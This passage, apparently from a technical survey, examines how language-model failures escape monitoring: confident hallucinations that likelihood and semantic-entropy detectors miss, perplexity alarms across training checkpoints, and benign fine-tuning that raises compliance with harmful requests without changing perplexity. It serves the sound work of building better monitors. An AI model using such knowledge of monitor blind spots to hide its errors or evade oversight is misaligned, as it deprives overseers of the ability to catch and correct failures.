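| First-token probability | 18 / 40 | 22 / 29 | 25 / 29 |
| Gap to the runner-up | 18 / 42 | 22 / 27 | 23 / 29 |
| Semantic entropy | 11 / 20 | 23 / 31 | 21 / 24 |

These percentages are shares of the errors on known questions, which are a small part of all errors. Mistral 7B knew the answers to 31.1% of Natural Questions. With everyday prompts, it got 9.2% of these wrong, and 39.6% of those errors were certain by first-token probability. It therefore made confident errors of this kind on 1.1% of all questions. It failed the knowledge test completely on another 64.2% of questions, so these confident errors make up only about 2% of its total errors. The true share of confident errors is probably larger, because neither study counts those on questions the model doesn't know.

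The term "high certainty" can also be misleading. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* lists one example for each of six models. The three examples from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, have first-token probabilities of 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49, so more than half of the probability went to other tokens each time. These answers count as certain only because the cut-off is low. The examples from instruction-tuned models, at 0.89, 0.98 and 0.99, are much more worrying. One of these models named J.K. Rowling, the author, as the publisher of a Harry Potter book with a probability of 0.99.

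Two of the six examples may not be errors. "Species richness" was marked wrong as the term for the number of species in an area because the reference answer was "biodiversity". Molly Parker was marked wrong as the actress who played the mother in *Lost in Space* because the reference named the actress from the original, but Parker played the part in the 2018 series. Grading mistakes like these probably inflate the high-certainty share, because a model tends to be confident when it is right. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* removed 10% to 45% of its hallucinations to avoid this problem, but some mislabeled answers evidently remained. In *HACK*, a manual check of 40 supposed hallucinations found one that was essentially correct. A sample that small can't rule out a mislabeling rate of 10%, which would matter when the high-certainty share is only 18%.

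### Why a different threshold or measure does not remove them

Raising the confidence threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct answers. In one test, about 20% of Mistral's hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9, so catching them would also mean flagging every correct answer at or below that level. Suppose a monitor checks 950 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, and flags 95 of the correct answers and 40 of the wrong ones. The other 10 errors are among 855 correct answers. If those errors are spread evenly across the confidence range above the threshold, catching them all would mean flagging nearly every answer.

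Changing the measure helps more in some cases. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, semantic entropy reduced the share of high-certainty errors from 40% to 20%. Part of this difference may come from a different number of false alarms, because each measure has its own cut-off. For the instruction-tuned Mistral, semantic entropy gave slightly higher shares of high-certainty errors than the other two measures.

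All three measures can miss an error when the model is very confident in it, because all three depend on the same token probabilities. If the first token of a wrong answer has a probability of 0.99, the gap to the runner-up is at least 0.98. Ten answers sampled at a temperature of 1 also have about a 90% chance of all starting with that token. If the rest of the answer is equally predictable, the ten answers agree and semantic entropy is zero.

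Sampling at a low temperature hides more of the model's uncertainty. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that has the same meaning in all 15 samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the wrong answer and 0.1 to the right one. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.988, so all 15 samples repeat it 83% of the time. Some self-consistent errors therefore leave a likelihood signal in the probabilities before temperature adjustment. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* likewise found more high-certainty hallucinations at 0.5 than at 1 when it measured certainty by semantic entropy.

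A score that compares internal states instead of wording still has the problem if it measures disagreement between answers. Wang and colleagues sample ten answers, take the internal state at the last token of each, and estimate how many different directions these states point in. This number, the effective rank, is 1 if all ten states are the same. Its AUROC, averaged over four question sets, was only 0.002 to 0.005 higher than semantic entropy's.

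It is less clear whether high-certainty errors are a separate kind of error. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* argues that they are, because the same questions produce them under different prompts. When certainty was measured by first-token probability, 18% to 36% of the questions that produced a high-certainty error under either of two prompts did so under both. The overlap was 3% to 13% for random sets of errors of the same size, but 10% to 29% for the errors with the lowest certainty. A question that gets a confident answer under one prompt tends to get one under another, so errors at any level of confidence would recur to some extent. The high-certainty errors could be the upper end of a continuous range.

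In *HACK*, methods that withhold an answer when certainty is low did badly on high-certainty errors. This was almost guaranteed, because the study selected those errors for their high certainty. The more useful result for someone building a monitor is that activation probes lost much less of their accuracy on these errors. Training a probe on examples that were 65% high-certainty errors added another 1% to 5%. However, *HACK* produced all its errors by changing the prompt, and errors in ordinary use may have different causes.

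### Semantic illusions and confabulations

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a looser test of what a model knows. They ask the same question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five sampling settings, none of which add information. If any version gets the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two" although they know the ark was Noah's. If every version gets a wrong answer and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation, a clinical term for false memories that a person reports without meaning to deceive. If the model never gets the question right but expresses doubt at least once, they call the error expressed uncertainty.

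One right answer is much weaker evidence of knowledge than six right answers out of six. A model that guesses correctly 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries and a 79% chance in thirty. Across the paraphrases of a typical semantic illusion, Gemma was right only 17% of the time and Llama 13%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, though they found that the labels became fairly stable after about ten.

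Kim and colleagues also use "confident" differently, to describe a response that doesn't express doubt in words, whatever its token probabilities are. A model may give a different wrong answer to every paraphrase, each in a confident tone, while spreading its probability over many alternatives. A likelihood signal could detect such a confabulation, but not one where the model gives nearly all its probability to the same wrong answer every time.

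Kim and colleagues argue that as models get better at abstaining when unsure, most of their remaining errors will be confident ones, which uncertainty signals are least able to detect. To test how seven uncertainty-based detectors handle the different kinds of error, they labelled the errors of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B in two ways, one using only instructions to answer and the other adding an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know".

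| Type of error | Share of errors, answer only | Share of errors, doubt allowed | Missed, answer only | Missed, doubt allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% | 34.2% | 50.4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% | 35.6% | 35.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% | 22.9% | 30.8% |

When the model was allowed to say "I don't know", most confabulations became expressed uncertainty, and the detectors missed half of the remaining ones on average. In both cases, the detectors scored responses to the original question alone, so the extra instruction changed only the labels. The result shows that errors the model would not withdraw when given this option are harder to detect than those it would. The miss rate varied widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points.

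If a deployed model abstained on everything in the expressed-uncertainty group and on nothing else, 68 of every 100 original errors would remain, and the detectors would miss 25 of those, or 37%. In the answer-only labelling, the detectors missed 34 of the 98 errors that were not expressed uncertainty, or 35%. Abstention would remove many errors and make the rest only slightly harder to detect, because nearly all the remaining errors are semantic illusions, which the detectors catch about as often as before. The argument may matter more for models that abstain more reliably than these two.

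A detector can also get credit for flagging responses in which the model may already have told the user that it is unsure. The uncertainty-based methods gave their highest average scores to expressed uncertainty, so a builder should report results on those responses separately. Kim and colleagues also found that stated doubt was the best signal for expressed uncertainty, while signals from internal states were best for confabulations.

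### Committed and persistent reasoning failures

The evidence so far comes from short factual answers, where the first few tokens determine the answer. A reasoning model's confidence may be low early in its reasoning even if its final answer sounds certain. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) asked whether the start of the reasoning predicts a wrong answer better than all of it does.

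They measured five likelihood signals at each token, including token entropy and the gap between the two likeliest tokens. For each signal they took the average and the maximum over the first $T$ tokens, with $T$ ranging from 128 to 2,048, and over the whole response up to the final answer. A simple classifier (logistic regression) used these ten numbers to predict whether the answer was wrong. The score was PR-AUC, the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against recall (the share of failures caught). A perfect classifier scores 1, and chance is equal to the failure rate. The comparison is the difference

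$$\Delta(T) = \text{PR-AUC}(\text{first } T \text{ tokens}) - \text{PR-AUC}(\text{whole response})$$

In a committed failure, prediction is best at an early window and gets worse as more text is added. Thoria and colleagues interpret the best window as the point where the model settles on a wrong approach. In persistent uncertainty, prediction keeps improving to the end. The researchers counted 14 combinations of model and test (some limited to one level of difficulty) as committed and 9 as persistent. The table shows some of the strongest and weakest cases. The differences are averages over resampled data, so they can differ slightly from a simple subtraction.

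| Model and test | Pattern | Best early window (tokens) | PR-AUC, early | PR-AUC, whole | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MATH-500 | Committed | 256 | 0.186 | 0.133 | +0.060 (0.016 to 0.132) |
| Gemma 4 31B, LiveCodeBench | Committed | 256 | 0.430 | 0.374 | +0.056 (0.015 to 0.105) |
| Gemma 4 31B, GPQA | Committed | 512 | 0.447 | 0.397 | +0.041 (−0.056 to 0.143) |
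| Qwen3.5 2B, GSM8K | Committed | 256 | 0.399 | 0.393 | +0.005 (−0.036 to 0.045) |
| GPT-OSS 20B, GPQA | Persistent | 2,048 | 0.469 | 0.517 | −0.048 (−0.109 to 0.005) |

MATH-500 and GSM8K test mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. On GPQA, 43 of Gemma's 198 answers were wrong, so a chance score is about 0.22. Both of Gemma's scores are well above that.

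Across the 14 committed cases, the differences ranged from +0.005 to +0.135, with a weighted average of +0.013. Even this small average is probably too high, because Thoria and colleagues chose the best of up to six windows for each combination and counted a case as committed only if the difference was positive. All 14 differences are therefore positive by definition. The labels are also hard to reproduce from the published numbers. Qwen3.5 9B on GPQA counts as persistent despite a difference of +0.029 at 400 tokens, while the 2-billion-parameter model in the table counts as committed at +0.005. The first two rows are better evidence because their intervals exclude zero, but they also come from the best of several windows.

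Average entropy over the early tokens can predict failure better than the average over the whole response, even if the model doesn't commit to an answer at any particular point. The whole response contains at least as much information as its early tokens, but averaging over it can dilute an early difference. For example, if entropy averages 0.6 over the first 256 tokens of failing responses and 0.4 over those of healthy ones, then 0.3 in both for the next 1,792 tokens, the gap is 0.2 in the early window but only 0.025 over the whole response. A classifier that received both averages might do better than a classifier that received just one.

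"Early" in this study means before the final answer. The only label is whether that answer is right, and nobody marked the first wrong step, so a signal that peaks at 256 tokens may come before, during or long after the mistake. If the model has already settled on a wrong approach by the best window, as Thoria and colleagues believe, a prediction made there probably comes after the mistake. It could still save the rest of the computation and stop a wrong answer from reaching the user.

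The early signal may also reflect the difficulty of the question, since hard questions can raise entropy from the first line and models fail them more often. Thoria and colleagues separated Gemma's MATH-500 results by difficulty, and the early window was ahead by 0.114 among the easiest problems (a wide interval, 0.012 to 0.265), so difficulty may not fully explain the signal. A stronger test would compare right and wrong responses to the same question, with the first wrong step marked in each failure.

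If committed failures repeat the same wrong answer, comparing several responses should detect them poorly. Thoria and colleagues tested this on GPQA by drawing 15 responses per question from one model with the committed pattern and two with the persistent one. Agreement between responses had a PR-AUC of about 0.78 for all three models, compared with about 0.42 for the likelihood signals from a single response. Adding the likelihood signals to agreement raised PR-AUC by 0.026 for the committed model and by 0.035 and 0.045 for the persistent ones. None of these gains was statistically clear, but they provide no evidence that agreement fails more often in committed cases.

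The same experiment offers some of the best evidence that confident answers can be trustworthy. Thoria and colleagues used the likelihood signals to decide which questions could skip the 15-response check. For Gemma, with signals from the first 400 tokens, none of the 20 questions that the check failed on was among the 30% with the most confident responses, and three were among the top 50%. For the persistent Qwen3.5 9B, 2 of 24 failures were in the top 30%. The result depended on excluding everything after the final answer. When the researchers included that text for Gemma, 7 of the 20 failures were in the top 20%.

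## Tracking perplexity across training checkpoints

Perplexity can also show how a model changes during training, if engineers measure it at each checkpoint on the same held-out text. Training software usually reports the logarithm of perplexity, the average negative log-probability per token, as the loss. Training works by lowering the loss on the training data. Engineers call the loss on held-out text the validation loss.

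An alarm on validation loss is reliable for some failures and nearly useless for others. The loss measures how well a model predicts text, but users care more about whether it answers correctly and refuses dangerous requests. A model can get worse at either without the loss rising, and its answers can improve even when the loss rises.

### Failures that held-out perplexity catches

A training run diverges when updates to the model's weights start making its predictions worse, sometimes within a few steps. The rise in loss can be very large. GPT-2's perplexity of 16.44 on a standard test text corresponds to a loss of 2.8, while a model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. Almost any threshold would catch a rise of that size, but measuring perplexity on held-out text adds little here because the training program already computes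 the loss on the training data at every step, and that loss rises too.

Overfitting, where a model memorises its training data, shows up only on held-out text. The risk grows when data is scarce and engineers have to repeat it. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary left-to-right models on 96 billion tokens each, as a baseline for diffusion models. One run never repeated any text, while another went through half a billion tokens 192 times. With few unique tokens, the models stopped improving on held-out text after a few passes and then began to overfit, and larger models overfitted more.

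Held-out perplexity also reveals some incoherence, because a model that can no longer form sentences will usually predict held-out text badly too. But fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) can produce a model that writes nonsense only in reply to certain prompts. Its perplexity on unrelated text may hardly change, so an engineer has to score the model's own output instead.

In each of these cases, the failure is a loss of predictive ability, so perplexity rises only when the failure begins. How soon the engineer detects it depends mainly on how often they run the test.

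Setting the threshold is harder for training runs than for responses, because each healthy run counts as only one example and few teams have many. With 20 healthy runs, a 5% limit on false alarms allows one. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 15% would still meet that limit in 18% of such tests.

### How confidence can outweigh accuracy

Veličković and colleagues use a simple model to show why a lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers. The model chooses between two answers and always has the same confidence $c$ in its choice. If it is right in a share $a$ of cases, its loss is

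$$L = -a \ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

The first term covers cases where the model is right and the correct answer had probability $c$, and the second covers cases where it is wrong and the correct answer had probability $1-c$.

Suppose one checkpoint has an accuracy of 0.90 and a confidence of 0.6. Its loss is 0.9 × 0.511 + 0.1 × 0.916, or 0.551. A later checkpoint has an accuracy of 0.80 and a confidence of 0.7, for a loss of 0.8 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.204, or 0.526. The later checkpoint has a lower loss, although it gives twice as many wrong answers.

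The reason is that the loss depends on calibration as well as accuracy. It splits into two parts:

$$L = \underbrace{-a\ln a - (1-a)\ln(1-a)}_{\text{lowest possible loss at this accuracy}} \;+\; \underbrace{a\ln\frac{a}{c} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-c}}_{\text{cost of miscalibration}}$$

The first checkpoint is badly underconfident, since it is right 90% of the time with a confidence of only 0.6. Its loss consists of 0.325 for accuracy and 0.226 for miscalibration. For the later checkpoint, these figures are 0.500 and 0.026. Better calibration lowers the loss by 0.200, more than the 0.175 that lower accuracy adds.

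Veličković and colleagues also solve the formula for the accuracy at which two checkpoints have equal losses. The next table applies this to the checkpoint with a loss of 0.551. A later checkpoint with the confidence in the left column has a lower loss if its accuracy is above the value on the right.

| Confidence of the later checkpoint | Accuracy that gives the same loss |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 90.0% |
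| 0.7 | 77.0% |
| 0.8 | 76.3% |
| 0.9 | 79.7% |
| 0.99 | 88.2% |
| 0.999 | 92.0% |

At a confidence of 0.8, accuracy could fall by more than 13 points without triggering a loss-based alarm. At 0.999, the later checkpoint would have to be more accurate than the first checkpoint to match its loss. As confidence approaches 1, the required accuracy approaches 100%, because a single wrong answer given with complete certainty makes the loss infinite.

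An alarm based on loss can also go off when a model has improved. A model that guesses, with an accuracy of 0.50 and a confidence of 0.6, has a loss of 0.714. If training raises its accuracy to 0.60 and its confidence to 0.8, the loss rises to 0.778. When accuracy starts at 0.5, it must rise by more than 5 to 10 points for the loss to fall under many increases in confidence.

Real models are more confident in some answers than others, so these numbers illustrate the effect but not its likely size. An engineer can check for the effect with little extra computation by recording how often the model's likeliest token is the actual next token in held-out text. If this accuracy improves while the loss gets worse, or the reverse, a change in confidence is the likely cause.

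To test how often ranking checkpoints by loss puts them in the wrong order, Veličković and colleagues trained a small model on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They trained it for 5,000 steps on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94, so checkpoints with a lower loss were nearly always more accurate. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. The most accurate checkpoint on these long strings had one of the worst losses and one of the lowest average entropies, which fits the explanation that its few confident mistakes raised the loss.

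This experiment tested a single small model on a task that Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, are known to handle badly beyond their training lengths, so it doesn't show how often large models behave this way. But held-out text usually comes from the same source as the training data, where the loss worked well in this experiment. If the loss ranks checkpoints correctly on held-out text, that is weak evidence that it will do so on users' inputs.

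### When a rising validation loss is a false alarm

Ordinary language models can also improve while their validation loss gets worse. Ni and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on 1.5 billion unique tokens, repeated 64 times. The validation loss eventually rose, the standard sign of overfitting, but the model's scores on multiple-choice benchmarks kept improving.

A model gets a multiple-choice question right if the correct option has a lower negative log-probability than every wrong one, however high all the values are. In a made-up example, training raises the negative log-probability of the correct option from 2.0 to 2.6 and that of the closest wrong one from 2.3 to 3.4. Both options have become less probable, so the loss on such text is higher. But the gap in favour of the correct option has grown from 0.3 to 0.8, so the model is less likely to switch to the wrong answer.

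Ni and colleagues found that after 3,600 training steps, correct options already had lower negative log-probabilities than wrong ones. Once the model began to overfit, both values rose, but the gap between them kept widening. The result was the same whether or not the held-out text resembled the training data. They suggest that repeated training makes the model overconfident about certain passages, which raises the average without changing the order of the options.

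The benchmark evidence has limits. In a similar run with one billion unique tokens, the left-to-right model scored 41% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene, and 29% on MMLU. Both tests have four options per question, so guessing gives 25%, and small changes in an MMLU score this close to chance mean little. Large models are also rarely trained on the same text dozens of times.

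Whether the rising loss is a false alarm depends on which failure the engineer wants to catch. A rising loss means by definition that the model is predicting new text less well, but it may also be an early warning of lower benchmark accuracy. Ni and colleagues report that accuracy eventually declines in some runs, but typically much later than the loss rises. They found a similar delay when they trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of code, repeated about 150 times.

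A rise in perplexity is a false alarm only if training ends before the decline begins. Since nobody knows when the decline will begin, stopping at the first rise could miss a real improvement, and ignoring the rise could take training past the best checkpoint. A reasonable response is to keep the checkpoint from before the rise and run the benchmarks more often from then on.

Comparisons between separate runs can mislead in the same way. Ni and colleagues trained models of equal size on text of low, medium or high quality. Benchmark results improved with text quality, but the models trained on medium-quality text had the lowest validation loss.

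### Failures that the average hides

A failure may also not show up in the loss, because the loss is an average over many tokens. As we have seen, one bad token barely affects the perplexity of a long response. Veličković and colleagues prove that a confident model must have failures of this kind on a simple copying task.

In this task, the model reads a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol, and then has to write the same string again. The proof rests on four assumptions:

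- The model is a Transformer that predicts from left to right and encodes token positions in a way that covers most current methods.
- It always writes the likeliest symbol.
- Its probabilities never fall below some tiny fixed value, so no single mistake has an infinite cost.
- There is an infinitely long string whose opening segments, of every length, it copies correctly, with a probability for each correct bit that exceeds one half by some fixed margin.

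The proof uses a result by Pasten and colleagues (2025), who showed that such a model gives nearly the same output probabilities for two inputs if they have the same length and last symbol and differ in a small enough share of positions. If the model copies a long enough string correctly, changing one bit of that string hardly changes the probabilities, because the bit is a negligible share of the input. The model still gives the original bit the highest probability at every position, so it writes the original string, which is now wrong in one place.

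That wrong bit adds a limited amount to the total negative log-probability. Dividing by the length of the string makes the amount as small as we like. If the model copies the original string with a confidence of at least $c$ on every bit, then for any $\epsilon > 0$ and any sufficiently long string,

$$L(\text{changed string}) < -\ln c + \epsilon$$

With a confidence of 0.999, the failed copy can have a loss barely above 0.001, and with complete certainty its loss approaches zero, the value for a perfect prediction. In the proof, the model receives its own earlier output as input, while in an ordinary held-out test it receives the correct text. This difference adds at most one more badly predicted bit, so the conclusion still holds.

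Veličković and colleagues checked the result with a string of zeros and the same string with its last bit changed to 1. They used Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose model from Google, and a small model trained on strings of up to 16 bits. As the strings got longer, the losses on the two strings converged, while the probability of copying the changed string fell sharply. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too soon.

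The theorem guarantees at least one failure at every length above some threshold, but it doesn't establish that threshold or how common failures are. No real model can copy strings of unlimited length. The assumption that the model always writes the most likely symbol also matters, because sampling introduces errors of its own. At a confidence of 0.999 per bit, a model that samples has a 90% chance of copying 100 bits correctly but only about one chance in 22,000 of copying 10,000. A model that samples therefore needs very high confidence to produce long, exact outputs, and that confidence also drives the loss on a failed copy toward zero.

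The same averaging weakens the signal that training would use to correct the mistake. Veličković and colleagues show that the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, also shrinks to zero for the changed string as the string gets longer. Their proof treats the error as vanishing at every position, which can't be right for the bit that the model gets wrong. The conclusion still holds because that bit's contribution to the gradient is divided by the length of the string.

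Perplexity has a similar problem with ordinary text in long documents. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, argue that perplexity poorly measures how well models use long inputs because most of the tokens in the average don't reflect that ability. Veličković and colleagues also cite Gelberg and colleagues (2025), whose models kept a low perplexity even when they couldn't access the relevant information. Many tokens in a long document are easy to predict from the preceding sentence, so a model can have a low perplexity without using anything from earlier pages.

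Fang and colleagues propose LongPPL as a replacement, which scores far fewer tokens. Veličković and colleagues agree that this would probably avoid the averaging problem, but they don't consider it a complete solution. Their accuracy formula applies to a single answer and doesn't involve averaging over a long text, so a more confident but less accurate model could still score better on the selected tokens. An engineer who cares about long documents should at least score answers to questions about the document separately and record how many are right.

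### Fine-tuning can change safety without changing perplexity

Held-out text can't reveal changes to behaviours it doesn't contain, such as refusals. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, but later fine-tuning can weaken this training, even on harmless data.

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, studied six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They generated 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses, checked that none concerned safety, and translated them into eight other languages. They then fine-tuned each model on one language at a time and gave it 440 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test. Another model judged whether each response complied. The table shows the share of English requests that three of the models complied with before and after one pass through the fine-tuning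 data.

| Model | Before | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Hawkins and colleagues also measured perplexity on WikiText2, a standard set of English Wikipedia articles. It fell after fine-tuning, with no drastic differences between the models. An alarm for rising perplexity would therefore not have gone off, even though Gemma's compliance more than doubled. Falling perplexity was not a reliable warning either, because it accompanied higher compliance in Gemma and lower compliance in Qwen.

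Perplexity also did not reveal a possible loss of ability. After fine-tuning, Qwen3 0.6B complied less often with both harmful and harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the model was breaking down. Its lower compliance with harmful requests may therefore have little to do with safety.

Measuring perplexity in the language of the fine-tuning data didn't solve the problem. Irish was the only language with a consistent shift in perplexity, which fell for Gemma and Qwen and rose for Llama. Native speakers judged 17% of a sample of the Irish translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% for any other language, so the data may explain the shift. Irish was also the only language in which fine-tuning did not sharply increase Gemma 3 1B's compliance, so the clearest shift in that model's perplexity did not accompany a large loss of safety.

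General ability tests can miss the same problem. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of database code. After five passes through the data, the share of malicious instructions that succeeded rose from 1.5% to 28.5%, while MMLU accuracy went from 68.5% to 68.8%. When they used 100 harmful examples instead, 95.5% of the malicious instructions succeeded and MMLU accuracy was still 68.1%.

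Their analysis of the training gradients suggests why safety can change without other abilities changing much. In Llama, ten directions accounted for 85% of the gradient for safe behaviour, but only 45% for mathematics and 35% for code. Updates for the harmless tasks also mostly pointed against the safety gradient. If refusal depends on a few directions in the model's weights, a modest change along them could remove it and leave most other predictions unchanged. This is an interpretation of gradient measurements, but it fits how the models behaved in both studies.

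Perplexity also helped reveal a misleading safety result in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned four models on tasks that included multiple-choice science questions and yes-or-no questions. Some of the models learned the answer format too well and replied to safety questions with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for labeling responses as safe or unsafe, judged many of these meaningless replies to be unsafe. In Qwen3 4B, the average rate of responses judged unsafe rose along with perplexity. Someone who saw only the safety results would have concluded that the model had become dangerous, when it had mainly become incoherent.

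These results don't contradict those of Hawkins and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Hawkins and colleagues had each fine-tuned model score a fixed set of Wikipedia articles. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had one fixed model, GPT-2, score the replies that the fine-tuned models wrote. A model can reply to a dangerous request in fluent, harmful prose without raising either score. If it replies with a stray letter, only the score on its replies is likely to reveal the problem.

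GPT-2's perplexity is also less reliable for very short replies. With a single token there is nothing to average, so a correct one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question could score as badly as a meaningless one. A high score is a reason to read the replies before trusting a safety classifier, but it doesn't prove that they are incoherent.

The same kind of error is unlikely to explain the rise in Gemma's compliance. Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned on open-ended responses, Gemma's compliance with harmless requests changed little, and their published examples are readable answers to harmful questions. To monitor for such a change, an engineer has to give every checkpoint the same set of harmful requests and check the responses directly.

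### Training on model-generated text

Models also learn from text that other models wrote. When each model trains on the previous one's output for several generations, rare words and facts can disappear and model quality falls. Researchers call this model collapse. An early warning looks useful here because the damage builds up over rounds of training, and a developer could stop between them.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned a language model on generated text. Perplexity on real held-out text rose sharply within one generation and then levelled off, so the published curves show no gradual rise that could serve as a warning. Perplexity rose less when 10% of the original data remained in the training set.

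Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, tested whether any signal comes before collapse in systems that take their own output as input. His main tests used stock-market data and a simulated film recommender. He accepted a detector only if it raised false alarms on 3% to 7% of healthy cases, so that no detector could look better by raising more alarms. No detector met this condition on either system. His own detector never fired at the setting he had fixed in advance. A looser setting on the market data flagged 3 of the 16 cases that collapsed, but also 9 of the 38 healthy ones.

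This result is less negative than it sounds, because the rule excludes detectors with too few false alarms as well as those with too many. On the recommender, the closest competitor flagged only 11.1% of the cases that collapsed, but that was eight times the rate for healthy cases, 1.4%. It failed because 1.4% is below the required range, although it would meet a 5% limit on false alarms. The market test had only 38 healthy cases, so a detector had to raise exactly two false alarms to be accepted.

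The language-model part of the study is much weaker, and Mullett presents it only as a secondary check. Without access to the original measurements, he read the perplexity values off a published figure by Shumailov and colleagues. The values cover five runs over ten generations, with and without some original data. He did not test any detector on these values at a matched false-alarm rate. The data could not have provided a useful false-alarm rate, because the only healthy measurements come from generation 0, before any training on generated text.

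He computed three warning signals from these values, and all of them changed in the expected direction. But each signal is a function of perplexity, and two of them show clearly why they can't come before it. One is the second difference, or the change in the rate of change. The other is persistence, which divides the current rise above the baseline by the largest rise so far. Here is how they behave in a made-up run where perplexity jumps once and stays high:

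| Generation | Perplexity | Second difference | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 30 | −10 | 1 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 1 |

Persistence reaches 1 at the first rise, however small, because that rise is the largest so far. The second difference needs three values and is largest in generation 2, one generation after the jump. Mullett's results follow the same pattern, with persistence near 1 in generation 1 and the largest second difference in generation 2. The third signal, based on how much the five runs differ, also changed sharply when perplexity jumped.

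On this evidence, perplexity changes as the model collapses, not before. However, one measurement per generation can't reveal a lead shorter than a full generation. Perplexity is also the measure of collapse here, so it can't also serve as an early warning of it. A proper test would need a separate measure of failure, such as the share of factual questions the model answers correctly.

There is some reason to think such a test would favour the separate measure. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on "knowledge collapse" in which models kept writing fluent, confident text well after their factual accuracy had begun to fall. It mentions this finding only in passing, so the finding is a lead to follow up, not firm evidence about timing.

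Validation loss could still lag behind factual errors. If 2% of held-out tokens depend on remembered facts, and their average negative log-probability rises from 1 to 3, the loss rises by only 0.04. Perplexity then rises by 4%, which might look like ordinary variation between checkpoints. The sharp jump in Shumailov and colleagues' data doesn't rule this out, because a jump in overall perplexity doesn't show when the model lost particular facts. An engineer would have to measure factual accuracy and perplexity on the same checkpoints, several times within each generation, and use runs on real data to set the threshold.

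Another option is to check the training data before training begins. Myakala and colleagues have three small models score each document and measure how much their average negative log-probabilities differ. Earlier research on detecting generated text suggests that scores from such models differ less on generated text than on human writing. The method combines this variance with two measures of vocabulary and compares the result with a sample of older human text. Setting the threshold directly from that sample produced four times as many false alarms as the limit allowed. The rate came close to the limit once they stabilised the statistics and set the threshold on separate human text.

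This check could come earlier than any checkpoint alarm, but it detects generated text, which may or may not cause harm. When Myakala and colleagues fine-tuned a model on contaminated data, they found no loss of accuracy that they could attribute to the contamination. Their generated text came from a single generation or from handwritten templates, so the experiment did not test repeated training. When they removed more flagged text than the true share of generated text, they also risked discarding useful human writing.

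## Building a monitor from several signals

Likelihood signals miss many of the failures described so far. Confident errors barely affect them, and loops change them only after the repetition has begun. To catch these failures, an engineer has to add signals that measure something other than likelihood. The engineer should first list the failures that matter in the system, because a signal that catches none of them only adds false alarms.

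### Matching signals to failures

| Signal | Failures it suits | Access needed | Added cost | Warning or detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Uncertain errors | Log-probabilities from the model | Almost none | Mostly detection; warning only if uncertainty rises before the onset |
| Emitted text | Loops, openly harmful content | The text | Almost none for a repetition rule; a second model for a safety classifier | Mostly detection |
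| Internal activations | Loops, high-stakes requests | The model's internal states, and labelled examples for training | Very little for a simple probe | Warning for some failures |
| Agreement with sources or tests | Confident errors in facts or code | Trusted documents, or code that the system can run | A search and a second model, or a test run | Detection, though possibly before the user sees the answer |
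| Task outcomes | Failed runs by agents | Logs of past runs and their results | Training on the logs, then little per step | Warning before the run ends |

(An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser.)

Limited access to a model often rules out some of these options. Sisodia (2026), in *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems*, notes that probes need access to the model's internals, while a separate model can monitor text and tool use from outside. With that access, probes take little compute to run. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured how much copying one layer's activations slowed a 7-billion-parameter model. The copying caused no measurable delay for single requests and slowed batches of eight by 0.067%, not counting the probe itself.

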